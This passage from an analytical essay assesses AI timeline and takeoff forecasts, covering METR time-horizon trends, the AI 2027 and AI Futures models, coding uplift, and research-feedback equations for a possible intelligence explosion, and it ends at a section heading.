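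Nobody knows much more about the requirement than they did in 2020, but because growth is faster, the same uncertainty now produces a narrower range of dates.

The AI Futures Project thinks that brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good track record, because Kurzweil's and Legg's dates now look far better than most of their contemporaries' forecasts. The method deserves some credit for this, but it has produced dates of 2010, the late 2020s, 2040 and 2050, so one of them was likely to look good eventually. It also fails the condition on parameters outright. Its main value today is historical, since modellers can now extrapolate from what AI systems actually do.

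### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its staff turn test results into a length of time. They pay skilled professionals to attempt each task, and usually take the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. They then run an AI system six times on every task and fit a curve for its chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours. The curve has the form

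P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/H)^b)

where H is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals H. The number b measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a system with a five-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of an hour and a quarter.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't quite mean that a system has an even chance of completing each two-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the system works alone for two hours.

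The last step is to plot the horizons against the models' release dates and fit a trend. METR uses an exponential because, for models up to March 2025, it fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A logistic curve, which eventually levels off, is hard to use before growth has started to slow, because tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

### How firm the doubling time is

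Time horizons have doubled about every six and a half months since 2019, and faster recently. METR (2026) estimated the doubling time for models since 2023 at 165 days with its old set of tasks and 131 days (4.3 months) with a revised set. The difference adds up to nearly six months over five doublings, although 131 days is just within the old estimate's uncertainty range. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months when measured only from 2024.

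The same analysis predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and this was easy only while it used a small share of their computing. METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, so the slowdown had not clearly arrived.

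METR's time horizon trend is much more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if the people METR hired were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months on a forecast date. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which can't be determined from the public data.

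The statistician William Fithian (2026) questioned whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor always adds the same difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, he reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming this. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AIs. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

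Fithian's result does not explain away the recent acceleration, which came on the stretch where each doubling should have been harder. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of four minutes in March 2023, 40 minutes in December 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. Horizons therefore doubled about every six months on the easy stretch, then every 3.4 months on the harder one. If the 12-hour figure is right, Fithian's result makes the acceleration more impressive.

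The 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is uncertain, with METR's 95% interval running from about five hours to 66. The lower end would mean that the time horizon has doubled every 4.7 months since December 2024, and the upper end every two months. METR needs tasks that a system fails to measure the limit of its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the revised task set as nearly saturated. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set are unreliable.

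One forecast shows how quickly this can undermine a prediction. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend alone would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. By 5 March, Cotra felt the forecast was already much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had covered half the distance in a few weeks (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). People could measure the target in January, but by May METR's existing tasks could test only the 15-hour figure. The November update added much longer tasks, so modellers can go on using the method.

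### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers who know nothing about the project, and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a day of an experienced employee's job. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, written about METR's original study, describes how METR's researchers scored tasks for "messiness" out of 16. The longer tasks averaged 3.2, with none above eight. They thought writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15.

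Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, partly because the tasks are unrealistic and partly because METR timed too few people, drawn from its own circle. The criticism of the tasks is well founded, and METR accepts much of it. But unrealistic tasks invalidate a forecast only if progress on them doesn't carry over to realistic ones, and by late 2026 there was some evidence about whether it does.

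*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often coding agents finish OpenAI researchers' real tasks without help. On work that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On work of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users.

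Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such company data to estimate that AI reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

A constant gap would delay forecast dates without changing the growth rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 22 months at METR's recent pace. Whether the gap is constant seems to depend on the reliability required. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's four percentages, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It doubles every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough, especially at 80%, where the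 curve extends well beyond the data, and researchers may have assigned harder work as the agents improved. Still, AI seems to be taking on longer work nearly as fast as METR's trend implies, while becoming dependable much more slowly. Forecasts of unsupervised work should therefore give later dates than the 50% trend does.

METR also tested AI systems' judgement for its November update. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked the systems to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful. The systems also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because nobody can quickly check whether an answer is good.

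### The AI 2027 timelines model

To get from a time horizon to a date, a modeller has to decide what horizon is long enough. The timelines model that the AI Futures Project published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does a research company's coding far faster and more cheaply than people can. Lifland thought this would require a horizon of ten years at 80% reliability, while a co-author thought six weeks would be enough. The two estimates differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings, which would take more than two years even at the recent pace, and no experiment has shown which estimate is closer.

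The model's other big choice was the shape of the trend. The forecasters gave roughly 40% to 45% to a "superexponential" curve like the one in the earlier toy example, with each doubling 10% shorter than the last. With a starting horizon H₀, a first doubling of T₀ months and a reduction of α per doubling, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ ÷ (1 − αt/T₀)^k, where k = ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − α)

The central values were 15 minutes for H₀, 4.5 months for T₀ and 0.1 for α, which makes k about 6.6. The bracket reaches zero at t = T₀/α, or 45 months, when the horizon becomes infinite. H₀ doesn't appear in that expression, so the date doesn't depend on what AI can do at the start.

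The critic who prompted Lifland's "least bad" defence, a computational physicist, made this a central objection. Going from 15 minutes to ten years of work, or about 20,000 hours, takes 16.3 doublings, which the curve completes in 37 months. Starting from 15 *nanoseconds* requires almost 36 more doublings, but the curve completes those in another eight months. At a constant 4.5 months each, the extra doublings would take over 13 years. In the team's published simulation, which mixed several curves, the nanosecond start left the most likely date in mid-2026 but moved the median to 2035.

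The model's forecast date barely depends on its starting point, which is strange because a forecaster could be wrong about present AI by a factor of billions and still get nearly the same date. Two other parameters, T₀ and α, almost entirely determine the date. The original version fixed α at 10%, with no allowance for error.

The critic also showed that the data barely constrained the curve's shape. Two curves with three parameters each fit METR's 11 published points almost equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other reached a horizon of a few months.

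The critic raised two further objections. First, the model shortened the wait again to allow for AI's help with research. When the critic ran that part backwards, it implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, while a co-author estimated the help from AI at between 3% and 30%. Second, the team's preferred version began with the date at which AI would master RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. The write-up presented a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement.

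Lifland replied on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo, and gave ground on several points:

- A graph that the team had shared widely didn't represent a typical run of the model.
- One argument for the superexponential curve, based on shrinking delays between training a model and releasing it, had to go.
- RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model at all.
- The write-up should have made clear that the forecasters had adjusted the RE-Bench dates, and that even the "exponential" case sped up once AI helped with research.

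Lifland agreed that the choice of function for the curve was fairly arbitrary, and said the model would ideally include uncertainty about it. But he thought some speeding up was plausible, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks should be easier than going from one day to ten. He also found the critic's alternative curve less plausible than his own. He added that without any such speeding up, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would fall a lot but stay above 10%.

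The intuition about very long tasks is reasonable, since someone who can manage a century-long project has probably learned most of what a longer one requires. But it concerns tasks far longer than any METR has measured, and it gives no basis for deciding whether the acceleration begins at a day, a month or a decade. The critic was therefore right that the model fails the conditions on structure and parameters. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, now list the dispute over the curve among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. They add that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would amount to full automation.

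### Revenue

The same team has also extrapolated revenue. In late 2025 it estimated the leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. Revenue would have to grow 5,000-fold to reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy. At that rate, it would get there in six years, at the end of 2031.

Revenue has the best-measured current value of these quantities, because companies keep accounts and investors read them. It also reflects what customers find useful, which a benchmark may not. Its growth rate is less well established. *METR Time Horizons*, written only a few months later, puts revenue growth at about tenfold a year, and at that rate the 5,000-fold increase takes 3.7 years.

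The threshold is also unclear. An AI industry earning $1 trillion might already have automated all coding, or might only have sold a useful tool to everyone. Choosing $1 trillion instead of $100 trillion brings the forecast date forward by more than three years if revenue grows 4.1-fold a year. Every earlier industry that grew this fast levelled off long before it took over the economy. The team accepts this but replies that AI could be the exception, because in principle it can do any kind of work. That may be true, but the team is assuming what the forecast is supposed to establish.

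### Coding uplift

The method that Lifland and colleagues now prefer starts from *uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a group's work. Their target is the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than its coding AI. The simple version of the model has three parameters:

U(t) − 1 = (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks the gain, which is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's central estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months would move the date to November 2027, and one of eight months would move it to June 2029.

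The threshold matters much less here than it did for time horizons. The team's full model puts the Automated Coder at an uplift of 32, and using 32 as the threshold instead of 20 adds less than four months. This improvement comes from choosing a quantity close to what the forecaster wants to know.

The present uplift is now the difficult value to estimate. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Respondents to an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average estimate of 4. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgement between these figures. The table gives the wait in months from August 2026 for different starting values.

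| Present uplift | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.2** | 23 | 33 | 53 |
| **2** | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| **4** | 9 | 13 | 21 |

The dates run from May 2027 to around the start of 2031, and none of the inputs is absurd.

The doubling time comes largely from surveys too. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25 and then, seven months later, 4. The gain rose from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold increase that implies a doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to 3.5 months because the later survey came just after an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo raises it to five, partly in deference to other researchers who think progress is slower. The team expects that employees exaggerate but points out, correctly, that a constant exaggeration wouldn't distort the growth rate. It would still distort the starting point. If the true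 gain were a fifth of the reported one, the date would slip by nearly a year at a five-month doubling time.

In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, which improved the evidence but did not settle the question. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that employees with access to the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Over the previous year, the company's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's range for the overall speed-up as 1.3 to 3, and notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's view that AI caused about 80% of that speed-up.

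The 12 and the 1.9 are compatible because a person can write code much faster and still wait for the same experiments to finish. A large uplift in individual work can therefore produce a small one in overall progress. But the estimate depends heavily on what someone decides to count. If 12 were the true coding uplift, the three-parameter model would put the Automated Coder less than four months away. Well-informed people had also disagreed about the overall speed-up shortly before METR reported. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, while Anthropic's estimate six weeks earlier was at least 1.5.

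Another problem with uplift is that its target is a company's preference between its engineers and its AI, which nobody will observe directly unless the company has to choose. Uplift will also get harder to measure as it approaches 20, because AI will be doing more of the work and fewer people will code without it. The method is a few months old, so it has no track record.

### Three anchors that agree

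Lifland and colleagues were surprised that time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and they took this as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. The agreement is some evidence of robustness because if the team had, for example, badly misjudged the horizon needed for full automation, the time-horizon date would probably have differed from the others.

But the three methods are *anchors* within one model. Each sets the effective compute that the Automated Coder requires, and the same equations then give the date when companies will have that much. If those equations overestimate the growth of computing power, all three dates are too early. The same people also chose the inputs for each anchor and could see the results from the other anchors.

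The data overlap as well. *METR Time Horizons* calls it "a bit suspicious" that time horizons, effective compute and revenue were all growing about tenfold a year, though its author leans towards coincidence as the explanation. If a single cause, such as the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, is driving all three, they will all slow when that cause runs out.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each method's date has a typical error of 24 months. The typical error of the average of three is

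24 × √((1 + 2ρ) ÷ 3)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors. If the methods are independent, ρ is zero and the error falls to 14 months. If ρ is 0.8, it falls only to 22, so two extra methods have bought two months of accuracy. Nobody knows the true correlation, but with shared equations, authors and causes it is unlikely to be near zero. Three teams working separately, with different equations and different data, would provide much stronger support by agreeing. Sarma and colleagues found that the field lacks even independent validation of its most influential models.

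### Where the chain to AGI breaks

Forecasts of computing power and investment a year or two ahead come closest to meeting the conditions, because much of the spending has already been committed and outsiders can check the results. Forecasts of benchmark trends over the same period come next. Several ways of analysing METR's data give similar growth rates, and Cotra's experience suggests that a forecaster who follows the trend can be too cautious without being wildly wrong. But benchmark forecasts need tests that remain hard for new models, and a good reason to think that the recent causes of growth will last through the forecast period.

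The inference fails at the step from a score to the automation of a job. A forecaster might correctly predict when AI will handle one-month coding tasks at 50% reliability and still not know whether a company could then do without its programmers. The thresholds differ by a factor of 80, and agents succeed at 79% of one kind of research task but 25% of another, so almost any answer is possible. Starting from uplift avoids part of this problem, but the people closest to the work disagree about how large the uplift is.

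Even a correct forecast for the Automated Coder wouldn't give a date for AGI. Coding is among the easiest kinds of work to check by computer, and therefore to train AI on, while AGI would also need the judgement that AI systems lacked in METR's newer tests. The missing abilities might arrive soon after automated coding if it speeds up research enough, or they might take decades.

The team's own forecasts show how much still depends on judgement. Lifland and colleagues make them conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so they are projections rather than predictions. Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that the Automated Coder arrives by April 2030. Lifland, who uses the same model and evidence, doesn't reach 90% until October 2070.

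## Takeoff forecasts tested against the conditions

The time between the Automated Coder and AGI depends on how much automated coding speeds up research and whether each speed-up makes the next one easier. Forecasters try to model both with the same feedback loop.

The idea of this loop goes back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In today's version, AI systems do research that improves AI software, meaning the algorithms, training data and code. Better software lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the chips it already has, and those researchers produce the next improvement. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus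 on software because a company can put an improved system to work almost at once, while better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction.

### An equation for research

Modellers usually start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = c × L^a × A^(1−b)

Here A is the level of the software, L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The number a describes how much extra researchers help. If a is 0.6, doubling the researchers makes progress only about 50% faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The number b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

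growth rate of A = c × L^a ÷ A^b

If b is 0.5, doubling the software level cuts its growth rate by 29% unless more researchers make up the difference.

While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Suppose AI systems take over all of it. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L becomes proportional to A. Replacing L with A gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(a−b)

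Researchers call the ratio a/b the *returns to research*. Progress accelerates if the ratio exceeds 1, because the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas, and continues but keeps slowing down if it is below 1.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes six months, and ten doublings together improve the software about a thousandfold.

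| | Returns (a/b) | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 0.6, b = 0.5** | 1.2 | 5.6 months | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| **a = b** | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| **a = 0.6, b = 0.75** | 0.8 | 6.7 months | 15.3 months | 100 months |

In the top row, the next ten doublings would take only 22 months, and the equation reaches infinity after 90 months. Nobody expects that to happen, and Chan and colleagues point out that returns must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

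The ratio a/b determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between a and b. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research and get 1.40 for a and 1.01 for b. Starting from a first doubling of 4.5 months, progress would become ten times as fast in about 17 months, and a year's worth of today's progress would then take five weeks. But a value of 1.40 for a means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) follows the usual practice of taking a to be at most 1. With the same ratio but a lowered to 0.6, the tenfold speedup would take 37 months instead of 17.

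### What today's data can show

While companies rely on human researchers, software and research labour can both grow steadily for years. The growth rate of A stays constant only if the gain from extra researchers exactly offsets the loss from harder ideas, which means that

a/b = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research labour

A record of software doubling every six months would therefore fit every row of the table. The rows differ only in how fast research labour must have grown to produce that record, doubling every 7.2 months in the top row, every six in the middle row and every 4.8 in the bottom one. Even after AI had taken over the research, the rows would be hard to tell apart from the software trend alone, because the second doubling would take within about three weeks of six months in all three.

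Both growth rates are uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of threefold to tenfold a year for overall software progress and two- to threefold a year for staff growth at leading AI companies. These ranges imply returns from 1 to 3.3.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, with estimates between 1 and 4. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a new estimate alongside others by Davidson and Thomas Houlden; Ege Erdil and colleagues; and Ho and Whitfill.

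| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI models and staff growth | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so most of these studies don't establish whether progress would accelerate. The exception depends on a rough measure of labour, since Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each area. Chan and colleagues explain that such a count can miss people in neighbouring fields if it is too narrow, or include people who contributed nothing if it is too broad.

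The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew very fast. Some software improvements, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Part of the measured return to research may therefore come from bigger computers, and that part would disappear if the supply of chips stopped growing. The estimates could instead be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

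### From some tasks to all of them

The equation assumes that AI already does all the research. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023, an early formal model of takeoff, also covers the period before that. Davidson splits AI research on software and hardware into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to perform all of them than to perform the first 20%. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more tasks, which speeds up research and raises effective compute further. A large difference in the compute needed makes takeoff slow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses a similar approach in its model GATE.

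In models of this kind, the tasks that AI can't do limit the benefit from the ones it can. If AI labour on the automated tasks became unlimited, the greatest possible speed-up would be

(1 ÷ share of tasks left to people)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. If every task is indispensable, σ is zero, and AI that does 80% of the tasks can make research at most five times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, a rule that computer scientists use for programs in which only some steps can run faster. With GATE's value for σ of 0.61, the limit is 62 instead of five. Modellers have mostly taken σ from studies of how machines replace labour in the wider economy, so a figure from outside AI research largely determines how much partial automation can achieve.

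Davidson and Houlden start after full automation, where those models are weakest, and estimate how fast and how large a software explosion would be. They convert gains in AI ability into an equivalent number of extra researchers working in parallel. Tadepalli objects to this kind of conversion because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

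Tadepalli's own model separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from *efficiency*, the amount of work it gets from each chip on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

Using METR's time horizons and the lengths of 96 of its tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. On that estimate, returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both above the threshold of 1. When Tadepalli varies all the inputs at random within plausible ranges, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of cases.

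The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out any shortage of computing power for training or experiments, and it assumes that the 60% rule holds for projects far longer than any METR has timed. A more useful finding is that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning the other five inputs together.

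### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers who could do every task would still have to test their ideas, and experiments need chips. Modellers often combine labour, L, and computing power for experiments, K, into a single quantity of research effort:

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If it is negative, each input limits what the other can achieve. If L and K both start at 1 and labour then becomes unlimited, research effort can only double when ρ is −1, but can rise to 32 when ρ is −0.2. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar speed-up of roughly 30 times, which would compress a year of software progress into 12 days. An explosion could therefore be very abrupt even if a computing bottleneck prevents it from being endless.

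Past AI research is evidence against a strongly negative ρ, because computing power per researcher has varied by orders of magnitude without either computing power or research labor becoming a hard limit. But this evidence is much weaker if researchers learn mainly from experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Those runs have grown along with companies' stocks of chips, so the number of such experiments a company can run may have changed much less.

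Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the relation in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline estimate, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, which would remove the limit. But if progress depends on experiments at the largest scale, computing power may remain a bottleneck. More efficient software might not help, because it could make the largest training runs more powerful in the same proportion as it reduced the computing power an experiment needs. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive.

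Ho and Whitfill get a less explosive result in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, using figures from AI companies. Software improved about threefold a year, while computing power for research grew 3.7-fold and staff grew 2.3-fold. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, the combined returns are about 0.96. But automation multiplies only the labour, so the returns that matter for a software explosion are a third of that, about 0.3. This is the case where ρ is zero in the equation above. Progress has no fixed limit, but extra labour helps so little that it still slows down.

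Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They ask how much each extra point raises research productivity, without modelling each bottleneck separately. With returns to research of 1, the loop sustains its own acceleration if each point raises productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Even if productivity quadrupled between the two models, as surveyed Anthropic staff believed, each point raised it by only about 9%.

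The team concludes that AI progress probably isn't yet accelerating on its own, though the value of a point seems to be rising. This conclusion depends on assuming that software and research inputs both grew threefold a year. If software improved tenfold, the highest estimate the team cites, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below 9%. The quadrupling is probably too high as well. If productivity only doubled, each point would be worth about 4%.

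### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a model that adds *research taste*, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It goes through three stages:

1. AI automates coding, ending with the Automated Coder.
2. AI improves its research taste until it matches the best human researcher. This is the Superhuman AI Researcher.
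3. AI systems do all the research and improve themselves until they reach superintelligence. The team defines this as AI whose lead over the best people is twice the best people's lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The same equations apply in all three stages. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it gains from each. The resulting research effort improves the software, which raises effective compute. Higher effective compute then improves coding and taste.

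Coding matters less and less as the loop continues, because a company with unlimited programmers still has a limited number of chips. Chips don't limit taste in the short run, since choosing better experiments gets more from the same chips. The team assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gains 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, and that AI taste can improve well beyond that.

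Whether better taste alone could sustain an acceleration is another version of the a/b question. With Lifland's central settings, doubling effective compute improves taste by about 19%, but the company then needs about 24% more research effort to keep up the same pace. Each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed therefore takes about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, taste improves fast enough that each doubling takes less time than the last. Takeoff can still be quick in the others, because the company's computing power also grows in the model.

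| Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Within one year** | 26% | 30% |
| **Within three years** | 43% | 60% |

The model's middle simulation takes about five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, while Lifland's median forecast was two years and Kokotajlo's was one and a half. Lifland's forecast was faster mainly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the rest of the economy. He also expected companies with plenty of AI labour to move towards research that needs less computing power.

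### The shape of the curve

All these estimates depend on equations that might have the wrong form. In Jones's equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity by a definite date. Ord shows that this result comes from the equation's particular form. If each AI researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the number of researchers, perhaps because they learn a little from each other, the software would improve at a rate proportional to A × log A. That growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

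Ord also replaces the smooth curve with steps. Each AI system has to design and train its successor before the successor can start on the next one, and Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, software can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large each improvement is. The largest training runs currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In the top row of the ten-doublings table, software is doubling every three months by the eleventh doubling. To go faster than that, companies would have to more than double the software with each generation, shorten the training runs, or improve existing models without retraining them.

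For a government this is more a correction to the end of the story than to its beginning. Progress that never reaches infinity could still be much too fast for a legislature to follow. Another doubt about the equations affects whether takeoff gets started at all. Modellers usually assume that

capability = A × T

where T is the computing power used for training. Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme alternative, in which better software helps only if there is enough computing power to take advantage of it:

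capability = min(A, T) × T

As long as T stays ahead of A, the two equations give identical results. If T stops growing and AI researchers continue to improve A, capability rises without limit under the usual equation but stops at T² under the alternative. Data from a period when computing power grew rapidly might fit both equally well. There is some evidence for a milder form of the alternative, since software for the initial stage of training seems to have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another possible reason for this difference, which is that companies were building ever larger models, so researchers looked for methods that suited those models and might have found different ones if the supply of chips had been fixed.

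In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on these disagreements. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe four pictures that participants had in mind:

- Automation compounds until AI does all the research and progress explodes.
- Automation increases, but each improvement yields too little to pay for the next, and progress fizzles out.
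- Some tasks resist automation and hold back the rest.
- Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

The workshop found that new evidence might not settle in advance whether AI progress will become an intelligence explosion or only a short burst, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. When AI automates another group of tasks, one person expects AI to automate the rest sooner. Someone else replies that the automated tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so AI has only reached the next obstacle faster. When AI fails at an apparently simple task, such as using a mouse, the optimist blames poor tools and expects a sudden improvement once someone fixes them. Both replies are reasonable, and the early data could look the same in either case.

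### Takeoff and the five conditions

The target is hard to measure because software level has no natural unit. Two observers could easily disagree about whether an AI system's lead over the best people was twice those people's lead over the median professional. Forecasters had a more definite target in a METR pilot study from August 2025, where they estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave 20% and the superforecasters 8%. People could check these forecasts later if companies released the necessary data.

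Known drivers are less of a problem if takeoff lasts only a year, because a company would do most of the research with chips it already had or had ordered. A slower takeoff depends more on the drivers. When one user of the AI Futures Model changed a setting for the growth of time horizons, the period between the Automated Coder and superintelligence grew from 2.7 years to more than four. A member of the team attributed the longer takeoff mostly to its later start, because computing power in the model is growing more slowly by then. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that a later takeoff would be slower, since companies would have accumulated many more chips.

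Takeoff forecasts clearly fail the condition on parameters. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend on running AI systems for research, and almost no evidence on how strongly research effort responds to better AI. The AI Futures Project's 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is 2 to 201 times. Automated coding would be a useful improvement at the bottom of that range, but at the top it would compress a year of research into about two days.

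More measurement could narrow these ranges, but it wouldn't establish that the equations still hold after AI takes over. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested models of this kind against growth of a few percent a year, whereas a takeoff model applies them to software that doubles in months. The main uncertainty is therefore how the dynamics behave under conditions nobody has observed, where the models have no track record.

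Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he didn't trust the AI Futures Model very much on timelines and trusted it even less on takeoff. He thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about the value of any parameter. Neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims that their task-based models describe the period after full automation well.

### Whether to model takeoff at all

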